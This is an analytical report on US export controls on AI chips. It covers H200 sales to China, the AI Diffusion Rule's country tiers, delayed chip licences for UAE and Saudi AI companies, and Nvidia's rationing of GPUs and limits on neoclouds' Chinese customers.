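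The testing requirement also made the 25% charge easier to collect. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips sent to an American laboratory have to pass through American customs. The government could therefore collect the charge as an import tariff, which the Constitution allows, before Nvidia sent the chips on to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes the same route through the United States and the anger it caused among those who wanted to deny Chinese developers computing power.

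Few chips reached China in the first half of 2026. Chinese customs officials had been refusing entry to the H200 since January. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that Washington had licensed more buyers by July, but deliveries were still negligible. ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200s in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts the American allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. In practice that meant Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

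Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to October 25, 2026, about 2% of its revenue. On November 17 Kress, by then interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping them and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Washington had already approved ten Chinese buyers, but several of the largest had obtained only about 10,000 chips each. Some 600,000 more were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports.

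That last number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At a reported price of about $27,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would pay for roughly 90,000 chips. Either Nvidia had not yet booked the sale of most of the chips in Hong Kong, or the count is too high.

Beijing's import limits would be reason enough for Nvidia to stop shipping, but there were also political reasons in Washington. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned as chief executive the week before, and BIS had tightened its rules again the day before Kress spoke. Nvidia also announced a board committee on national security and export controls. A Chinese analyst quoted in *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026) expected the committee to lead to "self-imposed restrictions". If so, Nvidia may now hold back sales that the government would allow.

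### The defense bill of December 2026

Congress has been trying to take some of these decisions away from the president. In July 2026 Republican Senator Jim Banks had his AI OVERWATCH Act added to the Senate's annual defense bill. Two related measures were also added: the Chip Security Act, which in its original form would require exported chips to be able to verify their location, and the Match Act, which concerns chipmaking machines. Beijing denounced all three as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two companies lobbied the White House to remove or weaken the chip provisions.

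Similar lobbying had helped keep another chip measure out of the defense bill a year earlier, but this time the three measures survived. According to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), they gained momentum after reports that Huang had had an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a company under investigation over chip smuggling. A senior House Republican released the text of the bill on December 8, with a House vote possible that week. The bill would still need to pass both chambers and be signed by the president, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

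According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and leave the H200 under case-by-case review. China cannot legally buy Blackwell chips now, so the ban would not reduce what it receives. But it would prevent Trump from offering Xi a scaled-down Blackwell chip during that period, a sale he has suggested several times.

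### What the controls have done to Chinese AI

China has received roughly 10% of the world's new AI compute since 2022, and would almost certainly have received more without the controls. China and the other destinations the controls affected in 2023 once accounted for a fifth or more of Nvidia's data center revenue, and Chinese internet companies have plenty of money to spend. But licensed sales understate China's access, because its companies also rent chips abroad and buy smuggled ones.

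Epoch's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, several times what Nvidia sold under licence in its best quarter of H200 sales. American prosecutors have brought increasingly large smuggling cases. On the day Trump announced the H200 policy, the Justice Department disclosed that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. In March 2026 it charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro, but not the company itself, over a scheme involving about $2.5 billion worth of servers.

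Black-market prices indicate that smuggling did not satisfy demand. In June 2023 Reuters found vendors in Shenzhen asking $20,000 for an A100, about twice the usual price. Two years later the *Financial Times* found servers with eight B200s selling in China for around 50% more than in the United States. The smaller premium may mean that smugglers had become better at supplying chips, or that buyers had more alternatives. Both figures come from a few dealers' quotes, so they are better evidence of a shortage than of its size.

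Chinese chipmakers have filled part of the gap. The market research firm IDC estimated that they supplied about 41% of the AI accelerator cards sold in China in 2025, with Huawei well ahead of the others. Cambricon, a smaller designer, reported revenue of 2.9 billion yuan for the first half of 2025, more than 40 times as much as a year earlier. But IDC's estimate is based on the number of cards, and Huawei's output measured in computing power is still only a few percent of Nvidia's.

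Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has a TPP of about 12,000, roughly three-quarters that of the H200. Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of them and performs about 1.7 times as much arithmetic as Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell system, but uses more than five times as many chips and about four times as much electricity, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. China has electricity to spare, so the number of chips is the more serious constraint. Under a plan Huawei published in September 2025, its first chip to match the H200's arithmetic performance will arrive only at the end of 2027.

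Huawei's early Ascend chips relied on foreign components. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that Huawei had used intermediaries to obtain more than 2 million dies from TSMC despite the controls. Huawei also relied on stockpiled Korean memory. As those stocks run out, its output depends increasingly on what Chinese factories can make without the best foreign machines. Some of the growth in 2024 and 2025 therefore reflects gaps in enforcement and may be difficult to repeat.

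The effect on AI models is harder to isolate. Epoch AI calculated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Chinese developers were already behind before the controls, and they have since learned from published research and from the outputs of American models. A steady lag could mean that the controls made little difference or that they kept China from catching up.

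Chinese developers say that a shortage of computing power holds them back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American companies could devote huge amounts of compute to research while his team used most of its own just to serve customers. Developers have a motive to complain about shortages, but these remarks were also unflattering to their own companies. The export controls probably do more to limit how many experiments a Chinese company can run, and how many users it can serve, than to prevent it from training one good model.

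### Whether sales create dependence

For years, Huang argued for selling AI chips to China. He estimated that about half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese, and he wanted them to write their programs for Nvidia's chips. Such programs usually rely on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and moving them to another maker's chips takes time and introduces errors. He argued that if Nvidia leaves China, Huawei will gain the customers, the revenue and eventually a software platform it can sell worldwide. In April 2026 he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News.

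DeepSeek's experience with Huawei's chips is good evidence of the dependence. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Ascend chips at the urging of the Chinese authorities. The attempt failed even though Huawei sent engineers to help, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's only to run the model. Cambricon's sudden growth also fits Huang's prediction that restrictions would drive customers to Chinese chipmakers.

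Opponents of the sales reply that China had decided to replace foreign chips long before 2022. It set up a national fund for the purpose in 2014 and kept to the policy in the following years, despite a steady supply of Nvidia chips. Beijing's conduct since July 2025 supports their argument. When Washington allowed sales of the H20, and later the H200, the Chinese government let in too few to displace Huawei or make Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia.

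Huang's argument that refusing sales speeds up Huawei is stronger over ten years than over two. Huawei can already sell every AI chip it makes, and the supply of dies and memory limits its output, so more customers will not lead to more chips this year. They may do so later, by paying for new factories and better software.

The opponents' best evidence is the amount of computing power involved. An H200 can do as much arithmetic as an H100, so ten companies with 100,000 chips each would add a million H100-equivalents. China's stock was probably around 1.7 million at the end of 2025, if it held about a tenth of the world's total. Full use of the licences could have increased that stock by more than half, with chips better than any Huawei will make before late 2027. Nvidia appears to have sold roughly 90,000 chips in its best quarter, which would have added about 5%.

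Nvidia also no longer has much of a financial argument for selling to China. The company estimated that the Chinese market for data center chips might have been worth about $50 billion in 2025. But its quarterly revenue more than doubled in the year to July 2026, to $96.2 billion, with very little of it from China. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress said that supply, rather than demand, was limiting the company's growth. While that lasts, Nvidia can usually find another buyer for a chip it does not sell to China.

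On present evidence, opponents of large sales of chips like the H200 have the better argument. Such sales would immediately give Chinese developers more computing power, and in return the United States would get a Chinese dependence on American chips that Beijing is working to end. The arguments over weaker chips such as the H20 are more balanced, because these chips add less computing power and might still keep some Chinese programmers on CUDA. But dependence is useful to Washington only if it can credibly threaten to cut off the supply, and each such threat has given Beijing another reason to buy from Huawei.

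## Country quotas and delayed chip licences for the Gulf

Export controls on China are easier to evade when the same chips are sold freely elsewhere. In its last week in office, the Biden administration therefore limited AI chip exports to most of the world, including many friendly countries. The Trump administration abandoned these quotas four months later and bargained with governments individually. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia announced large chip deals in May 2025, but their national AI companies did not receive licences under them until November. The US government never refused the chips, but it may have used the delay to extract investment, or the licensing office may have been slow.

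### The three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on January 15, 2025. Exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of it. The White House said in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that it wanted to stop smuggling, raise security standards abroad and keep the training of the most advanced models at home.

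Eighteen close allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy as many chips as they liked. Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran, remained shut out. All other countries fell into a middle tier with limited supplies. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, points out that this put India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland alongside Yemen. Poland and the Baltic states were also in the middle tier, although they belong to NATO.

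Each middle-tier country could have imported chips with a combined TPP of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the cap equalled about 49,900 H100s. Because BIS set the limit in TPP, it would have allowed fewer chips per country as chips became more powerful. CSIS calculates that the cap would have covered about 13,200 of Nvidia's newer GB300s, which have a TPP of about 60,000.

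Countries and companies had several ways to get more:

| Route | Who could use it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders | Any company in a middle-tier country | About 1,700 H100s a year, without a licence and outside the country cap |
| Government agreement | A country that aligned its export controls with those of the United States | Country cap doubled to about 100,000 H100s |
| National Validated End User | A vetted company from any country not under embargo | About 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027, outside the country cap |
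| Universal Validated End User | A vetted company from the United States or one of the 18 allies | 7% of its worldwide AI compute in any one middle-tier country and 25% in all of them, outside the country cap |

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) point out in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* that a buyer could have exploited the small-order exemption by setting up several shell companies to collect large numbers of chips without applying for a licence.

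### Malaysia under the caps

CSIS expected Malaysia to lose the most. Its data centers were on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, and nearly half of that capacity, or about 1,700 megawatts, was suited to Nvidia's newest chips. A rack of 72 GB300s draws roughly 130 kilowatts, so the 13,200 chips allowed under the country cap would have used about 24 megawatts. An agreement with Washington would have doubled that to 48. A Malaysian company that qualified as a National Validated End User could have added about 84,000 GB300s, or 150 megawatts, by the end of 2027. Together, these chips would have used little more than a tenth of the planned 1,700 megawatts.

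More than one Malaysian company might have qualified, but it would have been difficult. Applicants had to satisfy four US departments (Commerce, State, Defense and Energy) and show that they were cutting their dependence on Chinese suppliers. Many data centers outside the West use Chinese networking equipment because it is cheap, and replacing it is expensive.

American hyperscalers had a much easier process because they needed only one approval for the whole world and already had most of the required security procedures. The 7% limit also favored larger companies. A company with three million H100-equivalents could have put 210,000 of them in Malaysia, four times the country's own cap, while one with 300,000 could have put only 21,000 there. Oracle, a much smaller cloud company than Amazon or Microsoft, planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which CSIS thought would probably take it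 over the limit.

A middle-tier country that wanted more compute than its cap allowed would mostly have had to get it from data centers run by American companies, which remain under US authority abroad. The rule would therefore have increased Washington's power over foreign compute even where it allowed chip exports.

### Objections and withdrawal

India and Israel complained about their exclusion from the top tier. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in it, so a company could have bought chips freely for a data center in Germany but not for one across the border in Poland. Oracle's executive vice president, Ken Glueck, published three blog posts against the rule in less than two months, the first before its release.

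Defenders could answer that the rule left most of the market alone. More than three-quarters of the world's AI data center capacity was already in the United States and the 18 favored countries, according to figures CSIS cites from the research firm SemiAnalysis. CSIS still argued that telling a country it is unlikely to lead in AI is very different from telling it that it may not try, and that middle-tier countries might gradually build an alternative to American technology. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted to keep the tiers but add more countries to the top one, raise India's cap and drop the 7% limit.

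On May 13, 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Kharon, a company that analyzes sanctions and export-control risks, BIS called the requirements burdensome. BIS promised to rescind the rule formally and issue a replacement, but was slow to do either. It sent a new rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

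The quotas remained in the regulations. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, whether the press release announcing non-enforcement was itself a rule. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to judge for themselves the risk of not complying. BIS removed most of the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, in the rule that restricted renting chips to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

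The end of the quotas had both benefits and drawbacks for the Gulf states. Since 2023 they had needed a licence for every advanced AI chip, because the US government feared that some would end up in China. CSIS had expected the UAE to benefit from the Diffusion Rule, which would have given it a published allowance and a defined route to a larger one. Without the rule, BIS continued to decide each application separately, and the UAE had no official figure to which it could hold BIS.

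### G42 and its Chinese equipment

The UAE's leading AI company, G42, had close ties to China. It used Huawei equipment, and its investment fund owned shares in Chinese companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance. In January 2024 the chairman of the House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 on the Entity List.

G42 had already begun to cut its ties with China. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that it was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both the United States and China. It then sold its shares in Chinese companies. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in a deal that the Biden administration had helped negotiate, and G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its operations.

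Even then, the chips were slow to arrive. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy write that the wait for licences frustrated both Microsoft and the Emiratis. Axios reported an approval in December 2024, eight months after the investment. The approval covered a data center run by Microsoft, which had to keep out staff from embargoed countries and anyone on the Entity List.

Washington had therefore obtained a major concession before it licensed the chips. It addressed the security concern behind the controls, since Huawei equipment in a data center might give China access to American technology. The demands that followed in 2025 had much less to do with security.

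### The agreements of May 2025

During President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the UAE announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would be the largest outside the United States. G42 would build a one-gigawatt cluster there, called Stargate UAE, with American partners including Nvidia. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement for up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies in the country. In return, the UAE promised to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

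Saudi Arabia had just set up a national AI company, Humain, owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Nvidia said it would supply Humain with 18,000 GB300 chips at first and several hundred thousand chips over five years.

The licences came much more slowly than the announcements. In early October, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the UAE deal had stalled because Commerce Secretary Lutnick wanted the Emiratis to finalize their American investments first. The delay had frustrated Jensen Huang and some White House officials. A few days later, Bloomberg reported that BIS had issued the first licences, after the UAE made concrete plans to match the value of the chips with investment in the United States. They were for American companies' projects, and G42 received none. Microsoft later said it had obtained one in September.

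G42 and Humain finally got their licences on November 19, 2025. The Commerce Department authorized up to 35,000 GB300s for each company hours after Trump hosted Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman at an investment forum in Washington (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*). The crown prince had just raised his country's promised investment in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion.

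Measured by TPP, 35,000 GB300s equal about 133,000 H100s. That is more than two and a half times the Diffusion Rule's basic cap for a middle-tier country. But 35,000 chips is about a third of the 100,000 a year reportedly intended for G42, and 6% of the 600,000 that Humain had said earlier that day it planned to buy.

### Licence-free chips for the UAE

In July 2026 BIS went much further for the UAE by giving the Emirati government, G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 access to AI chips without a licence. It did the same for the local operations of American companies such as Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. A former Commerce official said the change would end the debate within the administration over licences for companies like G42 (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*).

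BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) justifies the looser controls by citing the UAE's support for the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026, and its reaffirmed promise to make "matching investments" in American AI infrastructure. The legal notice, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), values Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. That figure probably includes pledges and financial holdings, because US statistics put direct investment alone in the tens of billions a few years earlier.

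Senator Warren suspected another motive for the rule change. She said that the member of the UAE's royal family behind G42 had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. She also objected to the favorable treatment because of reports that technology might be diverted to China. The purchase would create a conflict of interest, but it does not show why BIS changed the rule.

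### Chips promised, licensed and delivered

Announcements are a poor guide to how much compute the Gulf has. The largest promised quantities are many times what BIS licensed in 2025, and there is little public evidence of deliveries.

| Date | Recipient | Promised or planned | Licensed | Delivered or running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | UAE | Up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, a fifth for G42 | | |
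| May 2025 | Humain | 18,000 GB300s at first, several hundred thousand chips over five years | | |
| September 2025 | Microsoft in the UAE | | Equivalent of 60,400 A100s | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s, under earlier licences |
| November 2025 | G42 | | Up to 35,000 GB300s | |
| November 2025 | Humain | 600,000 Nvidia chips | Up to 35,000 GB300s | |
| July 2026 | UAE government, G42, Core42 and approved American companies | | No licence needed | |
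| August 2026 | Humain | | | AMD MI355X systems running |
| October 2026 | Humain | About 27,000 Nvidia GPUs, starting in late 2026 | | |
| October 2026 | Stargate UAE | First 200 megawatts expected to operate in 2026 | | |

Microsoft's figures, published in November 2025, are the most useful because they separate chips already in place from newly licensed ones. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), the 21,500 A100-equivalents Microsoft had accumulated in the UAE equal fewer than 7,000 H100s. There seems to be no public count of the Nvidia chips that G42 and Humain have received.

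Humain has working AMD systems, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Its October plan with Nvidia covers up to 84 megawatts of capacity, and the large deployments begin in mid-2027. Of that capacity, 50 megawatts are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Much of the compute on Saudi soil will therefore not serve Saudi users.

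In late October, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were still due by the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). The 35,000 GB300s licensed for G42 would use only about 63 megawatts before cooling, so G42 and its partners would have needed further licences, or the exemption they received in July, to fill the first phase.

Hancock reports that Gulf governments also worry that the turmoil at Nvidia since Huang's resignation could make Washington more reluctant to approve exports. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expects Nvidia to honour its existing Gulf contracts but to check more carefully how its customers use the chips.

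### How waiting puts pressure on a buyer

The exporter applies for an American licence, so a foreign buyer depends on Nvidia or another supplier for news of the application. BIS regulations give officials 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, but this period is paused while they check the buyer or seek assurances from its government. If BIS intends to refuse, it has to tell the exporter why, and the exporter can respond and later appeal. While an application is pending, the exporter has no decision to appeal, and officials can truthfully say they are still reviewing it. Congress has also exempted these decisions from most of the judicial review that applies to other agencies' decisions.

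While waiting for a licence, the buyer has to pay for land, buildings, power connections and staff, and may also owe interest. In November 2026 Humain and the Saudi infrastructure fund Infra signed financing deals worth $667 million, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). If a company had borrowed that amount at an illustrative rate of 6%, it would owe about $3.3 million in interest every month, even if the chips had not arrived.

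The chips also lose value relative to newer ones. CSIS cites an Epoch AI estimate that AI hardware performance doubles every 1.9 years. At that rate, a six-month delay reduces a chip's performance relative to the newest hardware by about 17% (2^(−0.5/1.9) ≈ 0.83). The buyer can order a newer model instead, but may then have to apply for another licence and redesign the power supply and cooling.

The government causing the delay loses less. It can end the wait in a day without having to admit that it was applying pressure. Even the American seller may lose little while chips are scarce. The buyer, however, has few other suppliers, since AMD's best chips need the same licences as Nvidia's and Huawei has few to spare. Rhodium Group says the Diffusion Rule was also based on the assumption that Washington could set conditions for other countries as long as China could not offer them enough chips.

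Delaying a licence puts pressure on the buyer only if the buyer knows, or can guess, what would end the delay. Private demands and the timing of approvals are therefore the best evidence of whether a delay is a bargaining tactic or the result of a backlog.

### Backlog or bargaining

BIS was slow in 2025. Reuters reported in August that thousands of applications from American exporters were stalled, that experienced staff had left, and that one official called the backlog the longest in more than 30 years. Most of those applications did not involve the Gulf. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had warned in May that a policy of separate deals would overwhelm the Commerce and State Departments and might halt chip exports "by accident rather than design". The federal government then shut down from October 1 to November 12, and the licences for G42 and Humain were granted a week later.

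A careful security review could also account for some of the delay in 2025, even with a fully staffed office. G42's history with Huawei justified a longer review than an American company needed, and the Biden administration had kept G42 and Microsoft waiting without demanding investment in the United States.

But neither explanation accounts well for the order and timing of the approvals. BIS licensed Microsoft's chips for the UAE in September, during the backlog. It approved G42 and Humain, two companies in different countries with different histories, on the same day, at the end of a Saudi state visit. Their security reviews would be unlikely to finish together by chance, so at the least, someone chose the date for political reasons.

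There were also few licence applications to process. BIS expected its July 2026 changes for the UAE to save only about 50 applications a year, even though the changes covered military and industrial goods as well as AI chips. An overloaded office can delay even a few applications, but senior officials could easily have moved them to the front of the queue. They presumably had reason to, since the president had announced the deals himself.

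The reports about Lutnick are the most direct evidence of bargaining. Both relied on unnamed sources, but they agree that the UAE's investment plans affected the timing, and BIS has since confirmed that matching investment is part of the agreement. Washington most likely held back the UAE's chips deliberately until it had firmer investment commitments, while the backlog and the security review lengthened the delay and made it easier to excuse. The evidence about Saudi Arabia is weaker. The approval coincided with a larger Saudi pledge, but no comparable report describes Humain's licences being held up until a demand was met.

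It is harder to tell how much investment the pressure produced. The UAE had announced in March 2025, before the chip agreement, that it would invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and Saudi Arabia had made its $600 billion pledge in January. Some of the projects would have gone ahead anyway, since both countries' funds were already large investors in American technology. The delay may have done more to turn vague promises into specific projects than to increase the total.

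Washington can still put pressure on both countries. Saudi companies continue to need licences, and the UAE's exemption is partly temporary. G42 and Core42 have until April 6, 2027 to become American companies or apply to keep their status. The law firm Steptoe warns exporters in *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* that the two companies' approvals expire automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS could therefore restore the licence requirement for both companies by taking no action.

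## How Nvidia and cloud companies ration scarce capacity

G42 has not needed an American licence to buy Nvidia's chips since July 2026, but Nvidia still has to agree to sell to it. For most of the time since early 2023, Nvidia and the large cloud companies have been unable to meet demand for GPUs. They ration what they have, mostly for commercial reasons. In November 2026, however, reports emerged that Nvidia was also limiting how much capacity neoclouds could rent to Chinese companies. A supplier could also cite a shortage to hide an unrelated reason for refusing a customer, although no such case involving compute has come to light.

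### Choosing buyers instead of raising prices

A seller facing a shortage can usually raise its price until demand falls to match supply. Suppose Nvidia has 100 chips priced at $30,000 each and orders for 300. If raising the price to $45,000 would cut orders to 100, Nvidia could earn another $1.5 million. By keeping the lower price, Nvidia gives up that money but gets to choose its buyers. Each buyer it chooses saves $15,000 a chip and so has a reason to stay on good terms with Nvidia.

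Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s at around $27,000 each by the end of 2025, when Nvidia had 700,000 in stock, according to The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*. Some of those orders were probably padded, since a buyer that expects to receive a third of its order has a reason to ask for three times what it needs. Nvidia responded by demanding full payment in advance, with no cancellations, refunds or changes, according to Capital Brief's *Nvidia seeks full prepayment for H200s as China weighs limited approvals*. These terms discouraged padding and meant that the buyer would bear the loss if Beijing blocked the chips.

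Nvidia's prices are low only relative to demand, since its gross margin has mostly been above 70% in recent years. An auction would probably send most of the chips to the hyperscalers, which have the most money and are also designing their own chips. A handful of customers already account for a growing share of Nvidia's sales, and some of them may cut back. The Information's *Nvidia’s Growing Dependence On a Few Big Customers* gives this as a good reason for Nvidia to invest in neoclouds and AI companies. Allocating chips to neoclouds has the same benefit, because it keeps other large buyers in business.

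Nvidia also helps to finance these buyers. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compares the company to a central bank. A narrower figure, up to $32 billion, covers potential purchase commitments to neoclouds. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these commitments take effect only if the neocloud secures financing, deploys the equipment and gets Nvidia's approval. A neocloud may therefore need Nvidia's goodwill to get both chips and credit.

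Even very rich customers have had to ask for chips as a favor. In September 2024 Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said he and Elon Musk had spent a dinner "begging" Jensen Huang for GPUs. Huang has always watched closely how Nvidia divides its chips among cloud customers, according to The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia*. Faisal reports that Huang returned as chief executive in late November 2026 after briefly resigning.

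### The shortage of 2026

By the autumn of 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had largely sold out of large committed capacity through 2027 and had allocated part of 2028, according to remarks by Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reported in InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026). Customers reserve committed capacity by contract, often for several years. Jassy said Amazon was still holding back some capacity for customers who pay as they go and for Bedrock, its service for running AI models.

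Chip production cannot quickly catch up with demand because high-bandwidth memory and TSMC's advanced packaging are in short supply. Some cloud companies have also lacked buildings with power for their chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company had chips in inventory that it could not plug in.

Customers without long contracts have had the most trouble. InfoQ reports that engineers discussing Jassy's remarks said they had struggled to get even ordinary AWS servers on demand, and that other cloud companies had similar constraints. Their complaints suggest that the shortage had spread beyond GPUs, though they don't show how many customers went without. Bloomberg had reported in October 2025 that Microsoft was restricting new cloud subscriptions in parts of the United States, including Northern Virginia.

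Cloud companies also compete with their own customers for chips. In January 2026, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that its Azure cloud business would have grown by more than 40%, instead of 39%, if it had received all the GPUs Microsoft had installed in the previous two quarters. Microsoft had used some of them for its own AI products and research.

By late November there was also a sudden oversupply of servers, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that thousands of B300s, one of Nvidia's newer chips, went on sale after the US rule on remote access took effect. Their owners had bought many of them for data centers meant to serve Chinese companies, and Asian data centers began looking for American customers instead.

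This surplus is consistent with Jassy's account, because a startup that wants capacity inside AWS, next to its data, can't easily replace it with a server in Malaysia, and the buyers of the surplus chips still need somewhere to install them. But Nvidia's power to choose its customers depends on the shortage. If the surplus grows into the general glut that some expect in 2027, a neocloud that Nvidia turns away will be able to buy the same chips from someone else.

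### Customer lists and the right to take chips back

Nvidia now requires neoclouds to disclose their customers and each customer's capacity needs before it allocates any chips. It can also take chips back if the data center they were meant for falls behind schedule. The Information first reported both terms, and Faisal summarized them on November 30. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirements.

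The customer lists are commercially useful to Nvidia. If one AI developer asks three neoclouds for the same 10,000 GPUs, Nvidia may receive orders for 30,000. With the lists, it can recognize the duplicates and send the chips where someone will use them. It can also see which neoclouds serve Chinese companies, and which serve developers that Nvidia has invested in or that are moving to another maker's chips. A neocloud has no good way to find out which of these facts influenced its allocation.

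The right to take chips back extends an older policy. Huang told investors in February 2024 that Nvidia tried to allocate chips fairly, and that it made no sense to allocate them to a data center that was not ready. Faisal does not specify whether Nvidia can reclaim delivered chips. Nvidia more likely reassigns chips that the neocloud has not yet received or paid for, because neoclouds often borrow against their GPUs and lenders would object if Nvidia could take the collateral. But a neocloud that loses its place in the queue may also lose the customer waiting for the chips.

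Nvidia had begun vetting buyers more strictly before November. *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July the company more than halved its list of Asian customers cleared to buy its AI chips, with tougher checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan.

### The limit on Chinese customers

Reports in November 2026 gave three different limits on how much of their capacity neoclouds could rent to Chinese companies:

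| Date | Origin | Who imposed the limit | Most that Chinese customers could have |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 3 | *Financial Times* | Nvidia | 49% of the neocloud's services |
| By November 17 | Statement attributed to Nvidia | Nvidia | 50% of the neocloud's GPUs |
| November 26 | CNBC | Companies that sell Nvidia's chips | Nothing |

Nvidia told cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers, according to Stan's *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (2026). The first report of the requirement cited five people familiar with the matter. The requirement covered only new contracts. Nvidia's sales and regional teams passed it on orally and monitored compliance. Nvidia had introduced it worldwide over the previous few months, according to InternetUA's *Nvidia зобов'язала дата-центри продавати щонайменше 51% послуг не китайським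 клієнтам* (2026).

Under the 50% version, Nvidia would not sell to customers that rented more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies. *Nvidia stellt Chip-Verkauf an Kunden mit viel Vermietung an China offenbar ein* (2026), a German financial news item, had reported this version by November 17. Stan and Faisal both attribute it to Nvidia, though neither says on what occasion the company said it.

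The 51% quota and the 50% ceiling are almost certainly the same policy. Selling at least 51% to non-Chinese customers leaves at most 49% for Chinese ones, so the two versions differ only for a neocloud at or very near an even split. The more important difference is what the percentage measures. It applies to services in the *Financial Times* version, GPUs in the later version, and revenue in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026).

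For example, a neocloud might rent 5,500 older GPUs to Chinese companies at $2 an hour and 4,500 newer ones to everyone else at $6. Chinese companies would then have 55% of its GPUs but provide only about 29% of its revenue. The neocloud would break a limit on their share of GPUs but easily meet one on their share of revenue. Nvidia hasn't published the text of its limit, so its sales staff may have some freedom to choose the measure.

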